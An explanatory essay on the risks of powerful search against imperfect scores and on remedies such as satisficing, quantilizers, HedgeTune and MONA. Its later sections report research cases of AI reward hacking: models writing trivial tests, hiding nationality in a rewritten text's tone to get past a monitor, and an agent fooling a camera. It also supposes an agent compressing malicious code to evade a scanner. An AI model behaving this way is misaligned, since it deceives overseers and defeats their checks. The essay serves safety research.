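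A track record can help estimate how likely an unlisted failure is. Dantzig's first four diets each had a different absurdity, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next diet would contain a new one is 4/4, or 100%. Four cases are far too few for a reliable figure, and he was changing the problem each time. But anyone looking at that record should have expected another surprise, even without knowing what it would be.

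In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for revising probabilities when a new possibility comes to mind. Their *reverse Bayesianism* keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same. Suppose an engineer thinks a data error is twice as likely as a missing constraint, and gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. A colleague then suggests a fault in the scoring code, and the engineer gives that 1/4. The data error falls to 1/2 and the missing constraint to 1/4, so the data error is still twice as likely. The rule doesn't specify what probability to give the new possibility.

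The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that rationality does not always require this, because learning of a new possibility can give someone reason to reassess the old ones. Suppose an engineer thinks that a high-scoring circuit is probably a real oscillator but might owe its score to a faulty meter. Someone points out that the circuit could be picking up a radio signal. The engineer may then realise that the meter's leads could pick it up too, and should therefore raise the probability of a misleading measurement relative to that of a real oscillator.

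This objection is convincing. When a search turns up a failure that nobody expected, the team should add it to the list of hazards and also reconsider the hazards it had dismissed, since the team may have misunderstood the problem. Steele and Stefánsson also observe that people seem able to learn which situations tend to produce surprises, even if they can't predict the surprises themselves. The catch-all should therefore be larger for a first search in an unfamiliar domain than for the hundredth in a familiar one.

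The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford has argued from history that such surprises are normal. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he discussed how 19th-century biologists such as Darwin and Galton proposed theories of inheritance without considering alternatives that the evidence supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. He concluded that today's scientists are probably in the same position. If experts who work for decades on a few fundamental questions fail to think of good alternatives, a design team working for a few weeks probably does too.

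Stanford's critics mainly reply that the past is a poor guide because science now has far more researchers, better instruments and more ways of testing ideas than in Darwin's time, so good alternatives are less likely to go unnoticed. Stanford has answered that peer review and competition for grants may make modern scientists more conservative about unorthodox ideas. Neither side has a count of today's unconceived alternatives, and Stanford's argument, like the statistical estimates, depends on future cases resembling past ones.

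The same weakness is easier to see in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (Wolpert, 2022). Wolpert notes that every other species on Earth lacks the mental abilities to understand physical reality fully, and infers, by an admittedly crude statistical argument, that humans probably lack them too. The other species also lack mathematics and telescopes, so treating humans as one more draw from the same source is questionable. The conclusion may well be right, but the count of species is poor evidence for it.

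Lehman and colleagues raise a more practical worry, that protecting a system against known risks can increase its exposure to unknown ones. They point to the 2007 mortgage crisis, when lenders optimised against models that wrongly ruled out many risky loans failing together, and acted as if the danger were contained. A search that scores designs on ten listed hazards may likewise make them safer against those ten by giving up something that protected against an eleventh. This is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes, applied to safety measures. A team that includes its hazard list in the score should therefore leave some hazards out and use them only to check the winning design.

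### When the risk estimate is wrong

A team may combine all this into a calculation and conclude that the chance of disaster is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such a number at face value. It is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

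P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the report's figure, P(X | A), is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument.

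A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal's papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even though lives depend on it, hospital staff get the dose wrong roughly 1–2% of the times they give a drug.

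The mistake can be in the calculation, in the model or in the underlying theory. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to fears that particle accelerators could destroy the Earth. An analysis for a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory put the risk from one such scenario below two in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk it estimated. The collider had been running for five years when other researchers noticed a gap in the reasoning. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival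 as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. The corrected estimate was even lower than the original.

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN raised the same question. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who worked on its safety analysis spoke of odds of disaster below one in 10⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support that number. The collider has since run without a disaster, but this was the likely outcome even if the odds were far higher than the official estimate.

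A mistake in a moderate risk estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues say their argument doesn't forbid acts like dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove them safe. Without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems equally likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also accept that their own argument might be flawed, but even someone who thinks it has a 90% chance of being wrong should raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

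The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. If it is also one in a billion, the correction is zero. The formula therefore shows that a tiny estimate can't establish safety by itself, but it doesn't show that the risk is large.

For a search, P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is wrong, is sometimes fairly high. Suppose a team believes that one candidate in a trillion is harmful and plans to draw a thousand at random, which gives a risk of one in a billion. If the program actually builds on its best candidates, that calculation doesn't apply, and a harmful design with a high score may be quite likely to be chosen. A 1% chance that the team has misunderstood its search and a 1% chance of disaster in that case together give a risk of one in 10,000.

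A second, independent argument can reduce this risk much more than making the first more precise. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The 2008 safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments in sequence. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate. If they don't, they should also keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have exposed any danger. If that argument also fails, the long lives of certain dense stars show that any black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

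Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and testing whether the method correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. A team planning a large search can ask a second group to estimate the risk without seeing the first group's model. It can also predict how many minor exploits a small search will find, then run that search. If the team predicts two and the search finds 40, the team has no reason to trust the same method's estimate of one in a billion.

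## Searching less hard or in a smaller space

A team that can't trust its estimate of the risk can still change how it searches. It can settle for a good candidate instead of the best one, keep to designs it understands, or stop sooner. Each option gives up some of the benefits of a large search.

### Taking the first acceptable candidate

*Satisficing* means accepting any candidate that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Armstrong suggested it as a way to avoid siren worlds, because someone who chose at random among all the acceptable futures would probably miss the few that hide terrible suffering. A reader, Lumifer, proposed taking the first acceptable future found. Armstrong thought this was better than his own idea of picking the highest-scoring future from a limited number.

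Under Lumifer's rule, the length of the search doesn't affect the risk. The chance of a harmful result is the fraction of candidates clearing the bar that are harmful, so it depends on where people set the bar. In the earlier worked example, one candidate in 100,000 scores 6 but has a true value of −100, and the score is accurate for all the others.

| Rule | Candidates tried, on average | Chance of a disaster | Expected true value |
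|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 300 | 300 | 0.3% | 2.6 |
| First to score 2.7 | 288 | 0.3% | 2.7 |
| First to score 3 | 735 | 0.7% | 2.5 |
| First to score 4 | 24,000 | 24% | −21 |

A bar of 2.7 works best here and does slightly better than the best fixed number of draws. A bar of 4 does very badly because so few harmless candidates reach it. To set the bar well, people need a rough idea of how common the disasters are and how much damage they do. Even a low bar fails if most of the candidates that clear it are bad, as with the software patches that passed every test but were still wrong.

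Yudkowsky objects that a satisficing rule controls only one stage of a search. Suppose a machine accepts any plan for filling the cauldron with an expected score of at least 0.999. Adding four buckets of water passes, and so does flooding the workplace. If an earlier stage ranks plans by some other measure and puts the most extreme first, the flood may be the plan that reaches the final check. His example is a stage that proposes plans while trying to use as little disk space as possible. The machine might also build a second machine that maximises the score, since that would meet the threshold too.

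The household could make the same mistake in a few lines of code. If its program generates short shopping lists before long ones to save memory, and accepts the first list above some modest score, it will always return a single item, because salt alone scores at least as high as any other list.

This objection is much stronger for some searches than for others. A programmer can read a short program and check that it draws lists at random, but nobody can yet check every internal stage of a neural network that makes its own plans.

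### Drawing from a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule that also specifies where the candidates come from. Her *quantilizer* starts with a base distribution that people trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top share q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. Lumifer's rule is a special case if its candidates are drawn at random from the base distribution, with q as the share that meets the threshold.

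The guarantee takes only a few steps to derive. Let γ(a) be the probability of candidate a under the base distribution, and c(a) its hidden cost, which is zero or more. The quantilizer throws away everything below the top share q, then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1. This multiplies each of them by 1/q. No candidate ends up more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base, so

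E[c | quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) × E[c | base]

If the base produces one disaster in 100,000 draws and q is 1%, the chance of a disaster is at most one in 1,000. It is exactly one in 1,000 in the worked example, because all the disasters are in the top 1% by score. If all 33 million shopping lists are equally likely, a 1% quantilizer would pick a dangerous one at most once in about 10,800 weeks on average.

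The bound holds however bad the score is, and nobody has to know what the disasters look like. Taking the best of n draws has a similar bound, since it makes a candidate at most n times as likely as it is under the base. The best of 100 therefore has the same limit of one in 1,000, but its expected true value in the example is 2.4, against 2.6 for the quantilizer. Taylor proved that quantilizing is optimal among rules that limit harm in this way. A KL penalty does not limit individual outputs like this.

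Repeated use weakens the guarantee. A thousand independent choices, each with a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, have a 63% chance of at least one disaster, whereas the base distribution alone would have a 1% chance. The guarantee weakens further when harm takes several steps. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, each of which the base takes 1% of the time. The base will take all three about once in a million attempts. If those actions have the highest scores, a 1% quantilizer that chooses each action separately will take all three every time. For k choices, the factor of 1/q becomes (1/q)^k.

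MIRI accordingly warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, a single bold trade by a trading program may be harmless, while thousands may crash the market. The designers could restore the original bound by having the program draw whole trading plans from the base distribution and quantilize once. But choosing from the top 1% of whole plans will usually improve results much less than choosing from the top 1% at every step.

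The bound also depends on the assumption that hidden effects are always harmful. Suppose half of the base's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half have a hidden harm of 100. The hidden effects average zero, so the base looks safe, but the harmful actions might be the half with the higher scores.

A bigger practical problem is finding a trustworthy base. The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests using a language model trained on human text. People would ask it to describe how a good person would accomplish the task, take several answers and keep the best. The model might describe someone who mistakenly believes they are good. Asking for an extremely capable person would produce better plans but also riskier ones, such as a biologist's invention with unintended side effects. With a very small q, the selection could pick text that few humans would write, such as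 the plans of a deceptive AI posing as a human biologist.

The post concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model, because both the extra power and the extra danger come from moving away from ordinary human behaviour. It also takes many samples. A q of 0.1% adds about 10 bits of search pressure and requires roughly a thousand samples, and each further bit doubles that number. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that don't imitate people at all, not safer than the imitation itself. The commenter also thought that an unsafe base was a more serious problem than the trade-off between safety and filtering. That seems right, since the guarantee only limits the quantilizer's failure rate to a multiple of the base's own. By the 3/n rule, a team would need 300,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the base fails at most once in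 100,000 trials.

### Approved regions

People can also shrink the space. Bans do this badly, because the search moves to the nearest unblocked strategy. The alternative is to list what is allowed and exclude everything else.

If the household requires at least ten of the shop's 20 real foods, 19.7 million lists remain, or 59% of the original number. The search will still go to the edge of the approved region and return salt plus the ten foods that lower the average least. The week's meals would be dull, but one packet of salt among ten foods does no harm. The household could rule out the salt diet without having thought of it, just by knowing that people eat a variety of foods.

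Approving a region therefore requires knowledge of good designs, which people usually have, rather than the knowledge of bad designs that a ban requires. But an approved region also excludes good designs that nobody has thought of. If Krenn had approved only familiar arrangements of his optical equipment, his program might never have found the ten-dimensional one.

Drawing the boundary is also hard outside simple settings. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) accept in *MONA* that designers can set safe limits for a system that manages a data centre's workload and let it act freely within them. They think this works only where people know which actions are risky and there are few ways to achieve any given result. A general-purpose agent with access to a computer can achieve almost any result in too many ways for this to work.

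Armstrong suggested limiting the search to decisions that really matter for humanity's future. With 25 yes-or-no decisions, there would be about 33 million possible futures to compare. He thought so few futures were unlikely to include a marketing world, a future optimised to impress its inspectors, provided that none of the decisions involved switching on an AI that was trying to impress them. These futures would also be more likely to include an acceptable one than the same number drawn at random.

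The second claim is plausible, but the first depends on harmful high scorers being extremely rare. The 25-item shop also has 33 million candidates, and 31 of them are dangerous, including the highest-scoring one. A small space is safer only if people have some reason to think its top scorers are sound.

### Stopping early and hedging

Stopping a random search after the right number of candidates doesn't require an approved list, but someone has to find that number. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents HedgeTune, a method for finding it when a language model produces many answers and a reward model picks one. HedgeTune uses a sample of answers with known scores and true values to calculate the point at which more selection stops raising the expected true value.

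It can also tune a gentler rule, *soft best-of-n*, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to

e^(λU)

When λ is zero, the rule chooses at random regardless of score, and when λ is very large, it always chooses the highest-scoring answer. If true value peaks, it does so at the λ where higher scores no longer go with higher true value among the answers the rule chooses.

In one test, the researchers generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt, then reversed the score for the top 5% and left it accurate for the rest. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ gave an expected true value 10% higher than always taking the top scorer. They also tested reward models trained on comparisons with a quarter of the labels wrong, using a stronger reward model to supply the true values. With tuning, all the methods avoided the decline that comes from selecting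 too hard. When a score was misleading from the start, the best λ was zero.

HedgeTune can only correct errors that show up in its sample. In the worked example, a team that carefully evaluated 1,000 candidates would have a 99% chance of seeing no disaster. In that case the score would look perfect, and the method would lead the team to search as hard as possible. HedgeTune is therefore a good tool for common errors near the top of the ranking, but not for rare catastrophes.

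*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the selection rule without collecting true values for each prompt. It moves between a bold rule and a cautious one depending on how the scores are distributed near the top. Under the cautious rule, an answer's chance of selection is proportional to its score, so an answer scoring 1 is twice as likely to be selected as one scoring 0.5. Under soft best-of-n with λ = 10, it would be about 148 times as likely.

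Hsu and colleagues' theory favours a bold rule when very high scores are rare, because a cautious rule would hardly ever pick an outstanding answer, and a cautious rule when many answers score near the maximum. They call the second case heavy-tailed, but their scores have a ceiling, so the term doesn't refer to a few enormous errors. They report that adapting the rule did better than any fixed rule in tests of maths, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences.

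But the distribution of scores can't show whether the high ones are correct. Two reward models may produce the same set of scores even if one rates a terrible answer highly and the other an excellent one. The bound on the loss also includes the score's average error, which people can measure only by finding some true values.

### Planning one step at a time

Choosing one answer from a pool is simpler than choosing a series of actions, where every step may look harmless although the plan as a whole is not. Farquhar and colleagues deal with this case by shortening the agent's planning horizon. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent at step i learns to maximise its total reward from then on:

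r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_T

(Developers often give later rewards less weight.) Their method, MONA, replaces the future rewards with a single judgement:

r_i + A_i

Here A_i is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what actually happens. The agent then gains nothing at one step by preparing an exploit for a later one. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the exploit, because a strange preparatory step earns no approval as long as the overseer can't see how it would help.

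The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments they built to allow such exploits. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

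In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten version. The researchers generated the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the accuracy of the ordinarily trained model fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

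The third was a small grid where an agent earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole. The game ended once a camera detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead pushed one block in front of the camera and then put both blocks in the hole. An agent that looked one step ahead and was given good approval judgements pushed just one block into the hole, as intended.

The approval must not depend on results. When the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model did next in the loan task, the hidden signals came back. MONA also can't prevent an exploit that takes only one step, such as a program that checks for the expected test inputs and prints stored answers. So designers have to make each step small enough that people can judge it and that it can't do unacceptable damage on its own.

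These environments are small, two of them only two steps long, and the researchers chose them because ordinary training would go wrong there. They also expected ordinary training to produce collusion in another environment, where two agents bid in auctions, but it didn't do so reliably, and the comparison was inconclusive. The results are good evidence that the mechanism works, but they don't show much about how well it would work for an agent that spends days on a task.

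### The price of restraint

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to lower measured performance almost by definition. Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Because the score in Go is exact, restraint would have weakened play with no benefit. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because those systems could do only limited damage. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 weakens that reason, though nobody has shown that MONA would have prevented it.

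How much people lose by limiting a search depends on how much better the best designs are than merely good ones. Someone searching for a recipe loses little by stopping at a good one. In drug discovery, larger searches have found more potent molecules and bad candidates do little damage, so a cautious search might leave patients without a useful drug.

Competition makes restraint harder to sustain. If one firm in the worked example takes the first candidate to score 2.7 and its rival takes the best of 10,000, the rival's product is clearly better nine times in ten but far worse on average. Customers who see one product from each firm will usually prefer the rival's, and if the damage falls on other people, the rival has little reason to search less hard.

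Holding back is even harder for a firm when customers see only the score. The programming agent trained with MONA scored lower but wrote better programs, so a buyer comparing scores would have chosen the worse programmer. A firm that holds back may need a way to show customers its product's true value, or a rule that applies to its rivals too.

### Better scores and better inspection

All this is a reason to fix the score instead, so that a powerful search becomes safe. Yudkowsky describes the most ambitious version, an AI whose goal covers everything people care about, which would leave no unscored variable to push to an extreme. If someone told it to make people as safe as possible, it wouldn't take away their freedom, because freedom would be in its score too. He also lists a more modest aim, an AI that avoids large effects of any kind, but wrote in 2016 that nobody knew a formula that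 correctly captured this.

Partial improvements help, although Aouad and colleagues found that training a reward model on more comparisons brings only slow gains. Most developers correct a score after they notice bad behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues consider this reasonable for now, but point out that it works only if people can recognise the behaviour, find a fix that doesn't break the system, and replace the system before it does serious harm.

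Better inspection looks more promising in the worked example. Suppose a team takes the best of 10,000 candidates, inspects the winner and moves to the next if it finds a disaster. If the inspection catches nine disasters in ten, the expected true value rises from −6 to about 2.8, slightly higher than any of the restrained searches achieved without inspection. Reducing the search to about 2,600 candidates raises the value further, to 3.2. With a million candidates, the same inspection still lets a disaster through 63% of the time, because there are about ten to catch.

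So inspection lets people search harder, but only up to a point. The calculation also assumes that each disaster has the same one in ten chance of passing inspection. If the search favours candidates that look harmless, the real rate will be higher. Farquhar and colleagues compare training an AI against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics. They describe an agent that earns money by sending malicious code, which a scanner detects. If developers then train the agent on the scanner's results, it may learn to compress the code until the scanner misses it. Keeping the best inspection out of the score reduces this problem, but each time a team rejects a design and searches again, there is another chance of finding a harmful one that passes.
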